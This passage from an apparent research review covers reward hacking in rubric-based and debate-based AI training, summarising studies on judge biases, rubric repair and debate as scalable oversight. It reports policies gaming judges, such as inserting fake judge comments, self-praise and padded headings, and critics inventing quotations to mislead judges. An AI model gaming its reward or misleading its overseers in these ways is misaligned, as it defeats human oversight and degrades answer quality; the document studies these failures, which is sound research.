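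The team also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied the required content without stating it, or when it mentioned something related but different. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions.

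The team also found a way to choose a stopping point without the panel. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run. In three medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the smallest difference gave a panel reward at most 0.13 percent below its peak. With the snapshot that the training judge scored highest, the panel reward was 0.45 to 1.81 percent below its peak, so by this measure training past the peak did little damage even with the weak judge.

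A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one bias at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on a 27-billion-parameter judge's rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response itself. They tested each on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench.

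Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On the instruction-following data, the policy began exploiting the chosen words at step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Policies tended to discover a bias sooner if the feature appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. A feature that accompanies good work becomes more common as the policy improves, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation fits Luo and colleagues' robot, which learned to open the wrong drawer because that failure scored above average.

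On the instruction-following benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 31.7 percent to 33.3, while the three hacked policies fell to between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, two of the three hacked policies still finished above the starting model, though below the policy trained without a bias. In the two runs without hacking, the rewarded features were probably so rare in the tasks that the policy needed more steps to find them, so these runs don't show that those biases were harmless.

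### What the rubric leaves out

The Scale AI team also tested whether a policy could get worse even when the judge applied the rubric well. They had the same three-model panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent without it.

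On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Rubric writers can easily list what an answer should mention, but they can't list every way it might mislead. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

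The judges without a rubric still had written criteria, since their instructions named five qualities to score and told them to pay special attention to false claims. Part of the reversal therefore reflects a different choice of what to value. A developer might accept longer answers but is unlikely to accept less accurate ones. The result also makes the HealthBench curve for the strong judge less reassuring. About 76 percent of that benchmark's weight also rewards answers for what they include, so it may miss the same faults as the training rubric.

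A rubric can also contain a criterion that is wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write grading rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no prevention trials, but the generated rubric gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0 percent. An attacking model that had read the rubric gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the probability could not be derived scored 36.

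Across 150 tasks and eleven models that wrote rubrics, the attacker's invalid answer scored at least as high as the honest one in 8 to 26 percent of cases. These rates are uncertain because they can depend heavily on how the model that checks validity is set up. On a harder set of 45 tasks, changing only that setup moved the rate from 33 to 76 percent for the same answers. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in training receives only rewards and has to find such a flaw by trial and error.

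### Many criteria in one number

Combining principles can produce a ranking that none of them supports. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle as a voter and builds on a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues. Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model that is linear in a response's features, even when optimally trained, can score response B above response A when every voter prefers A. The problem can arise because one set of weights has to fit the votes on all pairs at once. It is relevant to methods like Constitutional AI, which train one model on labels from many principles. Scoring by the weighted share of rubric criteria met avoids this failure, because a response that meets every criterion another response meets, and at least one more, always scores higher.

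But a weighted share often produces ties between strong responses. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why errors among strong responses matter most. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. At $\lambda = 0.1$, where the KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.3 nats, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective draws 63 percent of its responses from the reference policy's top tenth by proxy score. At $\lambda = 0.05$, where the divergence is 2.0 nats, the share is 86 percent. The policy's quality therefore soon depends largely on mistakes in ranking the top responses, and mistakes among poor responses stop mattering.

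Ordinary rubrics are less reliable for comparing strong responses. Those that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone agreed with its own preferences on 66 percent of pairs from a weaker model but only 40 percent of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as wrong. GPT-4.1 then repeatedly compared the two highest-scoring responses in a pool from strong models and added criteria that told them apart, which raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 48 percent. Policies trained on the original medical and finance rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training. Because GPT-4.1 both helped write the rubrics and judged the policies, this experiment does not measure any difference between what GPT-4.1 prefers and what people want.

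### Dropping criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) located the turning point more directly. They trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, graded answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per token, so grading every training response with it would have been expensive.

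For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2 percent and declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score peaked near step 200 and had fallen about 22 points by step 600. If the training judge were too lenient by a constant amount, that could explain a gap but not a falling gold score. By the end, the science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. All of them reached the length limit, so truncation may explain some of the decline.

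The proposed remedy leaves out a random part of each rubric at every step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but no single trick is rewarded every time. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter policies trained on full rubrics with those trained on about half of the criteria at each step.

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
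|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gold score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Proxy-gold gap, steps 400–600 | 40.3 points | 38.4 points | 37.2 points | 29.5 points |

Dropping criteria barely changed the peak, which stayed near step 200 for the science policies. It mainly slowed the decline that followed, which shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points in science, so the policies could be optimized for longer before quality fell by any given margin. Dropping 60 percent of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

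The science result is more convincing than the medical one. Nearly all the settings had only one run. In one exception, two medical runs of the 4-billion-parameter policy, both with half the criteria dropped, averaged 26.2 and 23.1 percent late in training, while the run with full rubrics averaged 23.2. The two-point medical gain in the table could therefore be chance.

The same variation affects a refinement that removes similarly worded criteria as a group. Otherwise, a policy could still earn credit for a trick under a criterion that closely resembles the missing one. The team reported that removing criteria in groups beat removing them independently at every policy size in both fields. But for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, they compared only the later run of each method, and the earlier runs give the opposite result.

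### Repairing rubrics before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find a rubric's gaps before a policy could. In each of up to seven rounds, an attacking model writes a response meant to earn full marks despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

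The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs with known preferences. The repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0 percent for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. When the attacking model described possible defects without writing a response, accuracy was 71.7 percent. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria.

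Across three policies, training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. One 3-billion-parameter policy won 24.3 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for length, compared with 22.8 percent when trained on the next-best rubrics and 15.6 percent before training. The team did not report gold scores throughout training, so these results do not show whether the turning point moved.

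### Are explicit principles harder to exploit?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that written criteria are safer to optimize against than human preferences, at least when the criteria are prohibitions. A judge can answer yes or no to whether a response contains instructions for making weapons, and the policy only has to avoid a limited set of violations. Human preferences mix quality with a liking for flattery. The paper cites lower sycophancy in Anthropic's Claude models as support, but those models differ from their competitors in many other ways. A stronger reason to use written criteria is that people can inspect them and repair them one at a time, a process the *Rubric Armor* experiments automated.

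The rubrics in current experiments, however, mostly list things to include. Even with the strong judge, the Scale AI team's medical answers became 2.8 times as long during training, so explicit criteria did not remove the usual pressure toward length. A written list can also be easier to exploit than a learned preference. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so one template can earn credit on thousands of prompts. And a rater comparing two whole answers can penalize a fault the rubric omits, while a judge that only checks criteria does not.

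Written principles have an advantage for narrow safety rules because developers can often list the important failures in advance. Developers usually can't do this for the overall quality of advice or an essay, so comparisons of whole answers may withstand more optimization there, provided that raters can spot the faults.

No known study compares human comparisons with written principles by holding the policy and optimizer fixed, training once on each, and following quality past its peak. *Constitutional AI* comes closest, since its reinforcement learning runs shared their prompts and settings. But the policies trained with AI feedback started from the model fine-tuned on revised answers, while those trained with human feedback started from a pretrained model. The human labels also came from a period when instructions to raters had favored evasive answers. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for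 Language Model Safety* (2024) also compared written rules with human safety data and reported that the rules gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. That result doesn't show how much further a policy could have been optimized against either signal before quality fell.

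## Debate before a weaker judge

With or without a rubric, a judge can only penalize the faults it notices. Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for pointing them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. In most of the 2026 experiments, a *proposer* answers the question, a *critic* argues against the answer, and a judge decides whether to accept it. If the judge gives the proposer a reward of $r$, between 0 and 1, the critic gets $1 - r$.

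Without a critic, optimization favors the answer $a$ to which the judge gives the highest score, $J(a)$. With a critic, the proposer does best with the answer that holds up against the most damaging critique $c$:

$$\max_a \, \min_c \, J(a, c)$$

Proponents claim that debate withstands more optimization because the critic trains alongside the proposer. A fixed judge has the same blind spots throughout training, so the policy has the whole run to find them. In debate, once the proposer relies on a trick, the critic can earn reward by exposing it.

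In the three-response example, the exploit had a proxy score of 0.64 and the good answer 0.62. A critic would correct this ranking if it lowered the exploit's score by more than 0.02 beyond any drop in the good answer's score. But the rules of debate don't guarantee this, because the critic gains as much from talking the judge out of a right answer as out of a wrong one. Debate therefore also trains a model to mislead the judge. The case for debate depends on true criticisms being more convincing than false ones, even as both sides improve.

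### Elo ratings and the early experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) supported this assumption. The debaters could read a short story, and each defended one of two answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and any passages they quoted, and a program checked the quotes against the story. To make the debaters more persuasive, the team used best-of-n, drawing up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another language model predicted the judge would find most convincing.

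The team measured persuasiveness with *Elo ratings*. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A 100-point Elo lead means winning 64 percent of debates, and a 400-point lead means winning 91 percent. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale, where a one-point difference in reward equals about 174 Elo points. A debater's rating therefore works like a proxy reward, because it measures how well the debater pleases the judge and can be calculated without knowing the right answers. But it depends on the pool of opponents and on the judge, including the judge's biases. Debaters' ratings rose when Khan and colleagues let them write longer arguments, so the team imposed a word limit.

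In a tournament among 20 debaters, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate judgments, because optimization helped a debater more when defending the right answer. But in *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. With strongly optimized models, AI judges reached 76 percent accuracy in debates and 54 percent in consultancy, while human judges reached 88 percent in debates and 78 percent in consultancy.

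The optimization was light, at most 1.8 nats per argument for best-of-16, and persuasiveness leveled off beyond 16 samples. The choice of underlying model affected the ratings more than the selection did, so the tournament partly shows that more capable models make better debaters. The debates were also easier to judge than most would be, because they included checked quotations. Without these, a debater could invent a story to suit its answer, and accuracy fell when the team removed them.

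In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used training instead of selection. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a variant of DPO on debates against itself, again about stories that the judge could not read. Its win rate against an average version of the model rose from 31 to 67 percent. By the Elo formula, this is a gain of about 260 points, which implies that the final version should beat the first 82 percent of the time. It won 82.5 percent. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, while training consultants in the same way brought no improvement.

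Debate training also improved how the model argued. The trained debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than its first version did, while the trained consultant seemed to quote less and mostly repeated itself. The debater's arguments also worked on a judge it had not trained against, while the consultant's worked less reliably.

However, the debaters' replies to each other added little. Judges were 77 percent accurate after debates and 75 percent accurate when they read two consultants' arguments side by side, each written without seeing the other. Most of the benefit seems to have come from hearing both sides, so the study offers little support for the idea that an opponent exposes errors.

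Elo ratings can also measure the difference in ability between a judge and the models it oversees. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rated each model separately as a judge of debates and as a debater, then compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but debater ratings stayed flat. The team expected the flat debater ratings because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent.

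Engels and colleagues estimated from the fitted lines that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time when the overseen model's general rating was 400 points above the judge's, compared with 50 percent for a judge that flipped a coin. The estimate already allows for intermediate steps, in which each trusted model helps oversee a slightly stronger one. It comes from prompted models, so it reflects differences in ability rather than the effects of optimization, but training a policy against a fixed judge can also widen the gap in ability between them.

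### Optimizing each side separately

These debaters defended assigned answers, so the experiments measured whether the judge picked the right side. A developer mainly wants to know whether the policy's own answers improve. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment measured this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). They used a nested form of best-of-n that optimizes the proposer and the critic by separate amounts.

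For each question they sampled 50 solutions, and for each solution 50 critiques. The judge read every pair and gave the probability $J(a,c)$ that the solution was right. Suppose one side ranks its $N$ options from worst to best for itself. If it draws $n$ of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, it ends up with the option in position $i$ with probability

$$w_n(i) = \left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

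The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above position $i$, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. The calculation starts with the critic:

1. For each solution, rank the critiques by how far they lower the judge's score, and average the scores with weights $w_m$. The result, $V_m(a)$, is the solution's expected score against a best-of-$m$ critic.
2. Rank the solutions by $V_m(a)$ and give them weights $w_n$. This is the choice of a best-of-$n$ proposer that expects such a critic.
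3. Add up the weights of the solutions that are actually right. The total is the proposer's accuracy.

With $m = 1$, the critic takes part but is not optimized. The team can therefore optimize one side harder while holding the other fixed, without generating anything new. In some debates, the proposer also got a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, one question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, which is why the main experiments cover only 28 questions.

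The questions came from competitive programming, formal proofs in Lean and visual puzzles. Without a critic, raising $n$ from 1 to 20 (about 2 nats) increased accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming questions, the proposer convinced the judge more often but was right less often, so overoptimization had already begun. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy.

Optimizing the critic made almost no further difference. The team could not rule out a small effect, because selecting heavily from a fixed pool meant that the estimate depended on a few critiques. A rebuttal helped on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs, where letting the proposer think at greater length worked better than debate.

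Stronger critics did help on half of the ten programming questions, because they more often produced a numerical counterexample. One solution used a formula, guessed from a single example, for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The formula gives 6 for a center with two neighbors. One critic also calculated 6 and found no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being right. Another critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

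The correct value is 5, since the first step reaches one neighbor and getting to the other takes four more steps on average. The second critic was right to reject the formula, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge had to answer in one word without reasoning, so it had little chance to check. With more optimization, a critic might learn that any confidently stated number is enough to convince the judge.

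Arcadia Alignment considers success in this test "necessary but not sufficient" for success in reinforcement learning. It isn't sufficient because best-of-n treats each question separately and only chooses among responses the model already gives, while reinforcement learning can discover a trick that fools the judge on every question and use it every time. It is less clear that success is necessary. A critic might learn during training to find errors that it almost never finds at first, and best-of-n would miss that benefit.

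### Training both sides against a fixed judge

The fullest test so far comes from Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers trained a policy of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

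The same policy served as proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The proposer reasoned in private and wrote a solution that the judge could read. The critic read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. For comparison, some runs used the same judge without a critic, which is ordinary AI feedback, and another run rewarded answers that matched the known solution. The debate runs used the known solutions only to measure progress.

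Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). This is the correlation between the judge's accepting an answer and the answer's being right. Let $p$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $q$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, $R$ the share of all answers that are right and $A$ the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Then

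$$\mathrm{MCC} = (p - q)\,\sqrt{\frac{R\,(1-R)}{A\,(1-A)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth and −1 for one that is always wrong. It reveals failures that accuracy obscures. Suppose 750 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85 percent and its MCC is 0.60. If the policy then learns to get every right answer and 90 percent of wrong answers accepted, the judge's accuracy falls only to 77.5 percent, but its MCC falls to 0.28. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, so it can detect exploitation by either the policy or the critic.

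| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, or 45 percent of the gap between using the judge alone and using the known answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 percent. They acknowledge that this estimate is too high because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

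They consider the stability after the peak more important, and for most purposes they are right. A developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a signal that is safe to keep using is more useful than two extra points of accuracy at the peak.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily. The proposer learned to insert comments in its solutions written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the proposer did not learn this trick, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble over wording.

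In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, results were no better than with the judge alone. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that optimizing the critic added nothing. Both could be true if a fixed critic can handle a proposer that has moved two nats but not one that has spent a whole training run learning to fool the judge. This is only a guess, because the critics were different models on different tasks.

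### Slower training and short critiques

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate training to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Each step therefore probably changed the solutions less than a step in the comparison runs did, and debate may have held up for longer partly because quality followed a similar curve more slowly. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seed, so they do not show the effect of a lower learning rate alone.

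The policy changing more slowly probably isn't the whole explanation, because that would not obviously produce a higher peak, although gentler updates sometimes do. The team also matched proposers and critics from different points in training. Later proposers did better against a given critic until about 40 percent of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given proposer until about 25 percent. After that, neither side improved consistently, so the policy was no longer steadily getting better at winning. Still, the result gives only a length of training under one set of conditions, without a corresponding KL divergence.

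The second restriction was a limit on the critic's words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every problem, because the judge favored length. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. All three gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will by default learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

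This experiment therefore shows an advantage only for debate with short critiques. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and the word limit keeps the critic from explaining them fully. The limit also blocks only the bias that the team had noticed, so the critic can still exploit the judge's other biases.

Training on the reward overrode the models' prompts. The team usually prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, training still brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. This is an easy test of whether debate corrects bad intentions, because a prompted goal is much easier to unlearn than one acquired in training.

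To make the judge depend more on the debaters, the team stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited the verdict to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this weaker judge faster. A critic slowed the decline of the MCC, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as the normal judge's with a critique alone. The normal judge had gained nothing from a rebuttal in preliminary runs, presumably because it was already resisting exploitation.

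The debates themselves were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer replied in capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had both sides' claims than when it had only the critic's. This suggests that debate can still help a judge when both sides exaggerate, at least if each has some reason to mention the other's real mistakes.

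Two further experiments suggest that accuracy stopped short of the level reached with known answers because the critic could learn to recognize errors but had trouble getting the judge to act on them. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the team rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

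In the other experiment, the team trained on a fifth of the problems. Without a critic, the policy began exploiting the judge sooner than it did with the full set, and its tricks transferred to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. The policy can exploit much the same blind spot in the judge on each problem, but it has to find a different solution every time.

### When the critic exploits the judge

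Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent training experiment with a similar design but more mixed results. The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model working on MATH problems. It could already solve most of them, so the researchers cut its private reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then condemned it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

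Solutions were able to improve while the judge got worse because, as Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge only has to be informative on average. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same problem, so how strongly it favors right answers depends on the difference $p - q$, where $p$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $q$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

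Suppose three-quarters of answers are right, and the critic makes the judge so cautious that it accepts only 20 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. The judge then misjudges 61 percent of answers, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is only 0.18. But a right answer still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the proposer still has reason to solve the problem.

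Exploitation by the critic therefore has different effects from exploitation by the proposer. A critic that argues against every solution lowers $p$ toward $q$, which weakens the signal and slows learning. A proposer that gets wrong answers accepted raises $q$ toward $p$, and if $q$ exceeds $p$, training favors wrong answers and accuracy falls. The MCC declines in both cases, so a developer who tracks only the MCC could abandon a debate that was still improving the policy. This account fits one of Kenton and colleagues' runs, in which the judge was weakened and the critic was told to mislead it. Verdicts got worse, but the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as in normal debate.

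The concurrent experiment therefore contradicts DeepMind's results less than it first appears to. In both, proposers improved and critics without tight limits learned to browbeat the judge. The results differ on whether debate keeps the judge reliable. DeepMind's judge stayed reliable, but it was a stronger judge, the problems were harder and the critiques were short. Any of these differences could be the reason. The critic's false alarms are also harmful if a developer uses the critiques after training, for instance to help people review a model's work.

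### When a critic helps at all

Some judges gain nothing from a critic even before training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model debated and the weaker one judged. They compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer and no critic replies. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

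Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three, most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. The share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. Catching wrong answers matters more for training, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer rewards the policy for giving it.

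In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic to rely on. Transcripts showed it checking for itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Both unsuccessful pairs lacked both conditions, a better critic and a judge that checks its claims, so five pairs can't show whether either would be enough on its own.

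These conditions can also change during training. DeepMind's policy began slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems and then overtook it, so its critic probably helped the judge little at first. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals had almost no effect on verdicts after the first critique. However, they did not train any models, and they caution that arguments which don't change a verdict might still be useful in training.

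People may make better use of a debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate, but did not improve with a lone consultant. Among AI judges with no planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. In most other settings the AI judges gained little.

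The comparison favors the human judges, who started below chance and had far more room to improve than models that were already right 85 percent of the time. Also, no one optimized the debaters against either kind of judge. The finding still raises a concern about using debate for training, where the judge will nearly always be an AI model because reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can supply.

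### A form of debate that failed to train

Arguments often have many steps, and a dishonest debater can hide an error in a step that is too hard for the opponent to refute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to prevent this. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the one where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough to check. In theory, an honest prover should win if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and small errors in them do not overturn the main claim.

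Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models this way on questions about long stories. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning and trained the estimator to match a stronger AI model's verdicts on the final claims. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward stayed near zero or below. In a sample debate after training, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

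Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice, and they argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence can't show whether the incentives were unlearnable or the experiments were too small. Most of the work used a model with 1 billion parameters. Models with 3 and 8 billion did no better, but the largest needed four days for 120 rounds of training.

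The result also provides little evidence about how much optimization this kind of debate can withstand. In the main run, the prover's KL divergence from its reference policy stayed almost flat, so the policy had barely changed. The prover never got better at winning, which it would have to do before overoptimization could occur.

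## Whether the limit can be predicted before training

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers found the peak by scoring the policy with known answers, a gold model or human raters. A developer who trains on essays or advice may have none of these and see only the proxy reward, which keeps rising after quality starts to fall. Developers would therefore benefit from a low-compute test, run before training, that predicts how far a policy can be optimized against the reward model before this happens. Existing tests mostly predict how good the policy will be under light or well-tuned optimization, rather than this limit.

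### Benchmark accuracy

The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it scores the better response higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark designed to predict the result of a full training run, because such runs are too expensive to repeat for every reward model. It tests reward models on human preferences and on responses whose correctness a program can verify.

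Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one right response out of four. They ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on responses from one 8-billion-parameter policy, and averaged the results over seven evaluations of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with these averages, which means they explain about three-quarters of the variance. But best-of-16 is only 1.8 nats of optimization, so the result shows that accuracy predicts the early gain and provides little evidence about what happens with more optimization.

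With PPO, the relationship between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 reward models. The benchmark identified the worst ones, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 all led to policies of similar quality. Some top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all because they started from a different version of the underlying model than the policy did. This could happen even when both versions descended from the same base model. The researchers also tried several training settings and reported the best snapshot from each run. This is a sensible way to compare reward models if a developer can measure quality, but it leaves out any decline after the peak.

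A smaller study had less success even with best-of-n. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. All its rank correlations are odd multiples of 1/35, which is what rankings of six models would give. If there were six, values this large could easily arise by chance. The same rankings score 0.92 and 0.93 on NDCG, which gives most weight to the top places, but NDCG can be fairly high even when rank correlation is low. Two rival benchmarks with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.14 scored 0.66 to 0.70.

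### Measuring overoptimization directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, came closer to the question. They took 14 published reward models for mathematics and ran best-of-n up to 1,024 draws, or 5.9 nats, on 500 competition problems. They then fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold reward and to the proxy reward, and compared the two curves:

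$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $k$ is the largest distance measured, $f$ is the gold curve and $g$ is the proxy curve. A value of zero means that the proxy reward matches the gold reward. In one version the gold reward was another reward model's score, and in the other it was the share of correct answers.

Reward models with a low $\gamma$ produced better policies, and $\gamma$ explained more than 70 percent of the variance in PPO results. It was also strongly related to best-of-64 results on the same problems, but this is less surprising because best-of-64 is one point on the curve used to calculate $\gamma$.

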